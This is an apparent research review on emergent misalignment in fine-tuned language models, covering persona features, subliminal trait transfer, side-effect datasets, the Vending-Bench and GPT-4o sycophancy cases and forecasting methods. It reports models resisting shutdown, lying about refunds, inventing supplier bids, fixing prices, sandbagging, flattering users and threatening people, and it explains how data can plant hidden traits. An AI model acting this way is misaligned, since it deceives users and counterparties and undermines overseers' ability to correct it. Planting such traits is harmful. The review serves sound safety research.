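Training on insecure code affects most open models much less than it affects GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how the speaker would treat someone who had betrayed them. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun. But only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became significantly more misaligned with both of the random seeds used in training. Three other models did so with only one seed, so the result of a single training run can be misleading.

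Training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, produced significant misalignment in all 12 models. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that this is partly because their test asks about safety and harm, which is close to what this advice teaches. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, only seven of the 12 got worse. The medical result is therefore good evidence that these models became more reckless, but weaker evidence that their behaviour changed on unrelated matters.

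Training on flawed answers written by people rather than models has had mixed effects. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written data that included insecure functions from real software and poor answers to mathematics questions. The model gave misaligned answers only when its answers had also become somewhat incoherent, so some of the apparent misalignment may be damage to its general ability. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen models on the lowest-rated answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. This caused broad misalignment, but training on the highest-rated answers also caused some, so errors in the low-rated answers cannot be the whole explanation.

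The strongest effects come from bad answers that a language model generated in large numbers, all with the same kind of fault. Errors in a real company's records would usually be more varied and less frequent, which leaves an important gap in the evidence. Betley and colleagues accept in the review correspondence that emergent misalignment is unlikely in most realistic fine-tuning, where developers choose their data carefully.

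### The "persona" explanation

The leading explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that flawed training data strengthens the unpleasant ones. Before it becomes an assistant, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, including the words of villains, swindlers and sarcastic reviewers. Strengthening such a character raises the probability of bad car advice, which the training rewards, and of everything else the character might say. On this account, fine-tuning does not have to create the broad misbehaviour, because the model could already produce it.

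Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list h as a combination of a few fixed directions:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_nd_n

Here b is a constant, each direction dᵢ is a feature, and zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Almost all the z values are zero for any one piece of text, so researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. To find those that mattered, Wang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

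1. They ran the original and the misaligned models on 44 test questions and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
3. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations of the original model, replacing h with h + αdᵢ, to see whether this made its answers misaligned. They also subtracted it in the misaligned models, to see whether their answers improved.
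4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the greatest effect.

The most effective feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic-persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed much of their misbehaviour. Among the models trained on advice and code, the rise in this feature alone separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. A "bad boy persona" or similar character appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

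The experiments that add and subtract features are the best part of this evidence because they change the suspected cause and observe the effect, which is much stronger than a correlation alone. One concern is that Wang and colleagues selected the features on the same questions they used to measure misalignment. But when they instead ranked features by how much they rose on the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100.

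A single toxic character cannot explain all the misbehaviour, though. Adding the feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it give more false answers. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice to users, and no single feature reproduced either pattern.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises a chosen set of misalignment features during training, to stop the model from strengthening them. This works for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returns if training continues. These features may therefore be the easiest route to misalignment but not the only one.

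### Explanations based on data, circuits and lost safety training

Other researchers look for the explanation in the training data. Askin and colleagues built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. For instance, training on bad medical tutoring should affect financial tutoring more than medical summaries. The researchers confirmed the pattern with artificial data, in which they could control exactly how similar the tasks and subjects were.

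They also found that some prompts leave more room for misalignment than others. A question about a risky investment has many plausible harmful answers, while a request to summarise a passage of mathematics has hardly any. A judge rated how much room each prompt left, without seeing any answers, and prompts with higher ratings tended to get more misaligned answers after training. The persona account does not predict this difference between tasks on its own, but it is compatible with it, since a model might have acquired a nasty character that some tasks rarely reveal.

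A model's behaviour before fine-tuning seems to matter too. Zhang and colleagues compared trained models with the base model they ultimately came from on hundreds of questions. Questions that drew more harmful answers from the base model also tended to draw more from the trained ones. The correlation averaged only about 0.3, which would account for roughly 9 per cent of the variation between questions, so most of the variation must come from something else, including the fine-tuning data.

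A third group of explanations concerns which parts of the network produce the behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir studied attention heads, the separate units that make up a model's attention layers. In each of three models, they ranked 368 heads by how strongly each head pushed the activations in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, which would be very unlikely if the rankings were random. But some overlap was to be expected, because the models all came from the same original and the ranking used answers the medical model had generated.

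They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, all heads active | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that these heads contribute to misalignment in this model, although more than half of the misalignment remained after medical training. The test used only nine questions and one small model. The result is consistent with the persona account, since these heads might be what activates a persona feature.

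Fine-tuning may also simply erode a model's earlier safety training. Consistent with this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial behaviour deteriorated more. But a well-behaved model also has more room to deteriorate, and they acknowledge that the correlation may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. The results for models without safety training show that erosion cannot be the sole cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* observes that researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training methods, so nobody has yet been able to test the explanations properly against each other.

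### The *Mirage* critique

The most direct challenge to this research is evidence that misalignment can be easily reversed. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5 per cent. Askin and colleagues found that most of their sets of good answers reduced misalignment to almost nothing, whichever task had caused it. If this were generally true, developers could routinely end training with a small amount of good data and worry much less about side effects.

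To test this, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the opposite sequence, which started and ended with safe advice. At regular intervals they asked the model the eight questions from the insecure-code experiment and collected 50 answers to each.

At first the results seemed to support the optimistic view even more strongly than before. Training on risky advice made the model misaligned, but about 40 safe examples were enough to realign it. It then stayed aligned even when trained on risky advice again.

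Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and so did the apparent immunity. Safe data could still realign the model, but risky data could make it misaligned again. They do not explain how length produced the effect. One possibility is that 40 long answers amount to more training than 40 short ones because they contain more tokens.

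This seriously weakens the claim that a little good data fixes the model quickly and lastingly. It is also a good reason to check the length of the answers in the realignment studies by Wang and colleagues and Askin and colleagues, which used other data, though it does not refute their results. A developer who relies on a final round of good data should test the model again after any later training.

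The critique also weakens one proposed warning sign. Turner and colleagues had reported that an adapter's weights change direction sharply at about the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, around step 200 of the first phase, but the misalignment rate did not change at that point. In later phases they saw many smaller turns, whether the model was getting better or worse. Rao and colleagues did not test the persona features, which Wang and colleagues measured in activations rather than in weights.

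Rao and colleagues also found no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark that measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. This is only limited evidence against emergent misalignment, which appears mainly in answers to harmless requests, as they point out. The result agrees with the earlier finding that models trained on insecure code usually still refuse harmful requests.

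Rao and colleagues suggest more broadly that misalignment may partly reflect superficial features of the data, but they did reproduce the misalignment in both orders of training. Answer length cannot explain the original insecure-code result, because the same code did not have the same effect when it was openly requested. It also does not easily explain the number-sequence result, where the same model produced both the harmful and the harmless versions. The critique rests mainly on one model, one dataset and eight questions, so its results about realignment need replication too.

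### How firm the findings are

**It is well established that misalignment can spread beyond the fine-tuning task.** Several independent groups, including researchers at OpenAI, have produced the effect, and matched controls rule out the simplest alternative explanations. Schreiber and Goldstein, who are sceptical about how common it is, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six of their tests. The effect appears with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and in models with and without safety training.

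**How often it happens is much less certain.** The 20 per cent rate for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected partly because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6 per cent on the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had preregistered. A referee noted in the *Peer Review File* that the rate was around 3 per cent or less for every other model in the original experiments, but Betley and colleagues then reported much higher rates for GPT-4.1.

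Betley and colleagues replied that the exact rate matters little, since a model that tells even a few per cent of users to harm themselves is a serious problem. That is a fair defence of the claim that the effect exists, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether one dataset is riskier than another. A LessWrong forum post, *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, also questions whether all the answers that judges classify as misaligned really are.

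**The effect depends on both the model and the data.** Training on insecure code has a strong effect on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a few very large open models, but a weak or inconsistent one on most smaller models. Training on bad advice affects small models too. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment after training on insecure code, but most of it comes from models above 200 billion weights, of which they tested only a handful. Small size is therefore not a good reason to treat a model as safe.

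**Harmful and reckless advice is the best-supported change in behaviour.** It appears across many datasets, and in both the original eight questions and the 168-question test. But some of this behaviour may have spread less far from the training topic than it seems. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studied misalignment caused by examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning. It started with 64 questions meant to test broad misalignment and removed any that came close to finance, physical danger, medical safety, illegality or vulnerable users, which left only 35. A model trained on risky financial advice could therefore do badly on many such questions even if its behaviour on unrelated subjects hadn't changed.

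**Increased deception is plausible but harder to measure.** Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points when Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o, the largest change in their study. It also appeared in the reward-hacking models that passed the main misalignment test. But a model can also give false answers because it has lost knowledge, so a rise in false answers alone does not show that it has become deceptive. There is even less evidence about how these models would behave in real use. Most of the tests ask for a written answer, and Betley and colleagues caution that their results may not predict how much harm a model could cause in practice.

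## How far behaviour shifts after training on data that looks ordinary

Training data can cause side effects even when nothing is visibly wrong with it. A careful developer can keep insecure code and reckless medical advice out of a training set, but this is not enough to rule out side effects.

The oldest evidence concerns refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, widely used collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect.

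Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a refusal test on a few other subjects could miss much of the change. The risk depends on the training settings as well as the data, since larger training steps and smaller batches (groups of examples processed together) generally made the damage worse.

Innocuous data can also give a model a new tendency. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model on outdated bird names gave it a nineteenth-century persona.

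### Traits passed through number sequences

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
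2. They discarded every continuation that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

The training data for a Qwen student model, whose teacher favoured wolves, contained only numbers. With Qwen's default system prompt (a standing instruction that software places before each conversation), the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 per cent of its answers, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9 per cent.

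However, the effect was fragile. The figure was 50.4 per cent with an adapter of rank 32 but only 10.3 per cent at rank 512, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also usually depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. When Nief and colleagues trained the student with Qwen's default prompt but tested it without one, the rank-32 figure fell to 12.9 per cent, so a tester who left out the system prompt would have missed most of the change.

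Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of training with adapters. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it in Pythia-160M, a small model they trained with full fine-tuning instead of adapters. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to be the same model. For each teacher-student pairing, they counted the students that favoured the chosen animal more than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

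| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last column covers only the students that beat every control, so it overstates the typical effect. Traits can pass between unrelated models, but far more weakly than between copies of the same model.

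A short calculation suggests why copies are so susceptible. Suppose the student starts with weights θ, and the teacher is a fine-tuned copy with weights θ + Δ. If Δ is small, their outputs on any input differ by approximately g · Δ, where g is the gradient of the output. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by η(g · Δ)g. The overlap between this step and Δ is

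η(g · Δ)²

Because a square cannot be negative, imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's weights along Δ, and usually moves it towards them. The calculation fails for models with different starting weights because their gradients differ.

A statistical check might detect a signal in the training data that a reader cannot see. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. These random numbers still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in four OLMo models, so most of the signal in the OLMo models must come from something subtler than frequency.

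### Searching for ordinary-looking data with side effects

A reviewer might well reject a training set made of number lists or old bird names because it looks odd. Ye and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, looked for datasets that would not stand out. They call them datasets with surprising side effects, and define them by three criteria:

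- **The data elicits the behaviour.** A model fine-tuned on it shows the behaviour more often than before, by more than the statistical uncertainty in the original rate.
- **It reads naturally.** A judge model compares pairs of datasets and picks the one that looks more like real training data, which gives each dataset a rating like a chess player's.
- **It surprises a reader.** Leading language models read the data and try to name the side effect. The more often they fail, the more surprising the dataset.

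The researchers chose eight behaviours in advance, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if in the nineteenth century. They then searched for datasets in two stages. In the first, automated methods produced candidate datasets of about 150 examples, and an inexpensive judge scored a small Qwen model, with 1.7 billion weights, after training on each. A long search can favour datasets that score well only because the judge makes mistakes, so in the second stage stronger judges that had not been used in the search rescored the candidates.

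Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 passed, with at least 517 for each behaviour. One of them contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The judge rated this dataset as natural as real training data.

The total overstates how many datasets are hard to spot. To pass the second stage, a dataset only had to elicit the behaviour, and Ye and colleagues set no minimum for naturalness or surprise. All three models that chose from a list of the eight behaviours missed the intended one for 20 per cent of the collection, or about 1,300 datasets.

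Most of the effects also appeared in models other than the small one used in the search. Ye and colleagues trained five additional models, with one billion to 14 billion weights, on every dataset. For 72 per cent of the datasets, the behaviour became significantly more common in all five. The most surprising datasets, which all three models had missed, transferred less reliably: 53 per cent worked on all five of the additional models, compared with 84 per cent of those that the models had identified.

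Some of these effects may be benign drift. Ye and colleagues later examined 64 of the datasets and found that about two-thirds made the model resist shutdown, although only eight had been optimised for that behaviour. They suspect that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often met with a stock disclaimer. If so, many other datasets would have the same effect. Their criterion cannot rule this out, because it compares each trained model with the original rather than with models trained on ordinary data. The second gate in Chen and colleagues' forecasting benchmark is meant to make the latter comparison.

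Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for these datasets, so the collection shows that they exist but not how common they are. They argue that the collection is large enough to suggest many more such datasets exist, rather than a few coincidences. That may be true, but there are so many possible 150-example datasets that even a very large number of these could be a tiny share of the total. To estimate the risk of an ordinary project, researchers would have to randomly sample the datasets developers actually use, train a model on each and count the side effects.

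The effects may be less troublesome in practice. The behaviours were often still fairly rare after training, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues trained a model on the same data again. The datasets are all synthetic and much smaller than those used for commercial models, and the tests cover only single replies.

### Predicting a side effect by reading the data

Developers could test less if experts could spot a risky dataset by reading it. Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the 64 datasets and predict which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They excluded four people who failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions. Participants saw ten examples from each dataset, could open all 150, and typically spent 2.6 minutes per dataset.

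After the study, Ye and colleagues found that many of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. They therefore counted any behaviour a dataset caused as a correct answer, which raised the success rate of random guessing from 12.5 to 50 per cent. They also report the results under the original scoring.

| | Any behaviour the dataset causes | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
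| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only a little better than chance under either scoring method. Anyone who answered "resisting shutdown" every time would have scored about 67 per cent in the first column, because about two-thirds of the datasets caused that behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer for most of the datasets whose intended behaviour it missed, so its 86 per cent is partly due to a default answer that happened to suit this column. The second column is better evidence of its ability, since the same default would have scored only 12.5 per cent there.

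The test was easier than a developer's task because the researchers could choose from a list of only eight behaviours, but a developer would probably spend more than a few minutes on a dataset. Ye and colleagues also tried a version without a list, in which Claude Opus 4.8 suggested four possible side effects for each dataset. For 19 per cent of the datasets, none of the four matched the intended behaviour. Having a person or a model read the data can therefore help a tester decide what to check, but it cannot replace testing the trained model.

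### Removing training from Claude

Side effects of reasonable training have also reached a commercial product. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, such as other AI systems that try to cheat it. A model that buys and sells for a customer would need both. In the system card for the next version, Opus 4.8, Anthropic says this training contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. According to Ye and colleagues, this emerged only after Opus 4.7 was in use. Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8.

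The consequences were clearest in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, negotiates prices and keeps the machine stocked. Its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs, which created the simulation, had seen Opus 4.7 and other recent Claude models lie about paying refunds and use their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports only some price-fixing by Opus 4.8, and less than before.

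But Opus 4.8 was much worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it paid a supplier over $9,000 for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. When both models ran at the maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much they think before acting, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937.

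Removing the training had evidently caused new regressions. A programmer who reverses a faulty edit and changes nothing else gets the old program back exactly. Anthropic instead left some training out of a new model, which is a further change with its own side effects. A tester should therefore rerun the tests for whatever the removed training was meant to teach, as well as the tests for the fault it caused.

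An average score would have hidden the loss, because Opus 4.8 outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests, including benchmarks for financial analysis and business workflows. Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, although Anthropic's safeguards offset this in practice. Dropping the training against adversarial agents may have caused this vulnerability too.

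It is harder to say how much of the change came from that training. Anthropic states the cause in one sentence and gives no figures, and the two versions may differ in many other ways. Andon Labs had also seen deception in Opus 4.6, the version before Opus 4.7, so some of the dishonesty may not have been new.

Part of the financial loss may instead be due to reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. It ran out of working space more often and had to condense its notes more than twice as many times, so it may have lost useful details. At the lower "high" effort setting, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787, which was 27 per cent less than Opus 4.7's $7,971. The shortfall at maximum effort was 73 per cent.

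Results from later models suggest that business success and honesty are hard to combine. Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later Claude model returned to deceptive negotiation and lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the same kind of training was responsible without details of how the company trained these models. Andon Labs also notes that Opus 4.8 often realised it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently with real customers.

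### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The company's later account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually specific about how the update got through its checks.

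| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the good results from the automated tests and the user trial, and chose to release the update. It now calls this the wrong decision. Its researchers had been studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

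The user trial was a poor oracle for this fault. It measured approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had added those ratings to the model's training as a reward. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, the training will encourage flattery, and the flattery will look like an improvement in the trial. A useful test would have needed a different standard, such as whether the model still disagreed with a user who was wrong.

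The update combined several changes, including the new reward, better use of the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data, so it was not narrow fine-tuning. OpenAI had tested many such adjustments separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

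If changes can interact like this, testing each one separately is not enough. Five optional changes can be combined in 32 ways and ten in 1,024, and each combination would need its own training run. A developer can at least test the final combination thoroughly. OpenAI did, but it had no test for the behaviour that went wrong.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI restored the old weights, it could expect the old behaviour to return, but it also lost the update's improvements. Anthropic could not simply do the same without losing the other advances in Opus 4.8. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat problems of personality, reliability and deception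 as grounds for blocking a release.

### What the two cases cannot show

The accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI show that side effects can get past the checks of well-funded developers and reach the public. They don't show how often this happens, because companies mostly publish such accounts after someone notices a problem. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, with one known failure. Other updates may have had side effects that nobody detected, so one in five is not a reliable estimate of the rate. Most companies publish far less about their updates.

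Both cases also leave the cause uncertain. To establish it, Anthropic would have to train two versions of Opus 4.8 that differed only in the business training, and OpenAI would have to retrain GPT-4o repeatedly, leaving out one change at a time. Neither account describes such an experiment. Ye and colleagues could attribute side effects to fine-tuning with much more confidence because they started from the same model and used the same training method each time, but their datasets were small and no company had used them in a product.

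## Predicting which behaviours will change before training

Change-impact analysis lets a programmer estimate what an edit could affect before running any tests. For a language model, a developer would estimate the impact set, meaning the behaviours that could change, from the fine-tuning dataset and the old model. A developer who could do this would be able to repair or drop risky data before training, and would know which tests to run first afterwards. Since fine-tuning could change any behaviour, the estimate has to give each one a probability rather than a yes or no, much as Facebook's system did for each test.

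### A benchmark for forecasts

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, each naming a model, a fine-tuning dataset and one of 16 failure modes. The forecaster gives the probability that the failure mode will emerge, meaning it will increase significantly and by more than benign drift. To find the right answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on various combinations of 32 datasets and tested the resulting models.

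Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one subtle fault in one field, such as financial answers that predict exact price movements without mentioning any uncertainty. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The remaining 16 come from Dolci and UltraChat, two public collections of training conversations, and in ten of these the researchers replaced between 10 and 50 per cent of the data with faulty examples. Every test question pairs one of the five strongest models with a dataset that was not used to build the forecaster. The failure mode emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions, or about 22 per cent.

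The main measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the failure mode emerged has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 70 and 30 per cent to two failure modes that emerge, and 50, 20 and 10 per cent to three that do not. Pairing each of the two with each of the three makes six pairs. The failure mode that emerges has the higher forecast in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

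| Forecasting method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model to be trained forecasts its own changes | 0.45 |
| Leading models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting questions | 0.68 |
| How often the failure mode usually emerges, and nothing else | 0.71 |
| Leading models shown how weaker models changed after the same training | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Four signals combined by a formula | 0.80 |

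For the second row, Chen and colleagues tested 17 leading models. They gave each model 100 training examples, a definition of the failure mode and the rule for what counts as emergence. All 17 did worse than a baseline that ignores the dataset and only counts how often each failure mode had emerged in earlier training runs.

### Four signals and a formula

The best forecaster splits the problem into four numbers:

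1. The base rate, α, is how often the failure mode emerged when the researchers fine-tuned weaker models on other data.
2. Coherence, γ, measures how deliberately the dataset seems to push towards the failure mode. One language model searches all 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns, and a second model turns the report into a score from 0 to 100.
3. Spillover, B, is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failure modes. Data that pushes hard towards one kind of misbehaviour tends to cause several, and B had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged.
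4. Susceptibility, b, is how often the old model already picked the misaligned answer.

A logistic regression then converts the four numbers into a probability. Each signal enters as its distance from its own average, in standard deviations:

s = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12 per cent. It rises to 48 per cent if coherence and spillover are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71 per cent if the failure mode is also unusually common (α = 1). If coherence and spillover are both one standard deviation below average and the other signals are average, the forecast is 2 per cent. Coherence and spillover are almost perfectly correlated (0.97), so the formula uses one to adjust the other. The negative weight on γ therefore doesn't mean that targeted data is safer, and the AUROC is just as high without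 γ.

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged. The Brier score also depends on their size. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the failure mode emerged and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Forecasting 22 per cent every time would score about 0.173. The formula scores 0.134, a modest improvement. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the same four numbers to combine itself, it ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the constant forecast's.

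Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as "mostly a dataset-level hazard estimator", and their breakdown of the results supports this. A failure mode's base rate is the same for every dataset, so it cannot rank datasets by risk. The full formula, which also takes the dataset's contents into account, ranks them with an AUROC of 0.79. Within a single dataset, however, the AUROC for ranking failure modes is 0.84 whether or not the forecaster has read the data. A developer who has already chosen a dataset and wants to know which of the 16 failure modes to test first would therefore do about as well by starting with those that emerge most often.

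### Removing the examples behind a bad forecast

A developer with a worrying forecast might prefer to repair the dataset. Chen and colleagues first tried this on a mixture of harmless answers, sycophantic business advice and coding help that showed sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A model that looked for bad examples without the forecast caught 2 per cent of the sandbagging examples, or 9 per cent with more neutral instructions. With the forecast, it caught 21 per cent.

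They then filtered 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations. The forecast-guided filter removed 244, so they also trained models on data with 244 conversations removed at random. The table shows how much training raised the rate of misaligned choices, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-guided filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
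| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On GPT-4.1, removing conversations at random worked better than removing those the forecaster chose, and a second run of the forecaster gave the same result. The researchers also held long simulated conversations with the GPT-4.1 versions, and a judge rated how concerning their behaviour was on a ten-point scale. The filtered version scored only 0.04 points lower than the unfiltered one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Filtering was more useful when there was plenty to remove. After the researchers made a tenth of the data sycophantic, filtering cut the rise in misaligned choices by 26 per cent on one model and 59 per cent on another.

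### Simulating the training inside the old model

A forecaster that only reads the data can miss signals like those in the number sequences that passed on a love of wolves. The old model's activations might reveal them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a way to imitate fine-tuning without changing any weights:

1. Run the old model on the training examples and record its activations at the last token of each.
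2. Average these to get one list of numbers, h̄, for each layer.
3. Ask the old model a test question, and while it answers, replace each layer's activations a with a + ch̄, where c sets the strength.
4. Count how often the unwanted behaviour appears.

For Qwen3-14B, this took between 18 and 27 per cent of the computing time of real fine-tuning. The researchers tested it on datasets designed to make a model prefer something they never visibly mention. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the intended favourite.

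| Planted favourite | Old model | Predicted | After real fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions are good. The third has the right direction but is far too low, predicting Reagan in 22 per cent of answers when the real figure was 98. The fourth has the wrong direction. The method also underestimated the figure for pandas on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, predicting 23.2 per cent when the real figure was 63.4. On safety, it overestimated the effect of training Qwen3-14B on harmless instructions. It predicted that the rate of unsafe answers would rise from 40.75 to 52.10 per cent, but the rate rose only to 44.85.

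Much of the difficulty comes from choosing the strength c. With only four of the Reagan examples, the predicted rate was 15.6 per cent at strength 1 and 17.6 per cent at strength 2. It fell to zero at strength 3 because the model was producing nonsense. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the actual rate after training, a developer could not choose the strength that way before training. Every example in these datasets also showed the bias, and a mixture with ordinary data would probably be harder to interpret.

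### Persona vectors and the spread of values

A more targeted method looks for one trait at a time. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it shows the opposite:

v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite)

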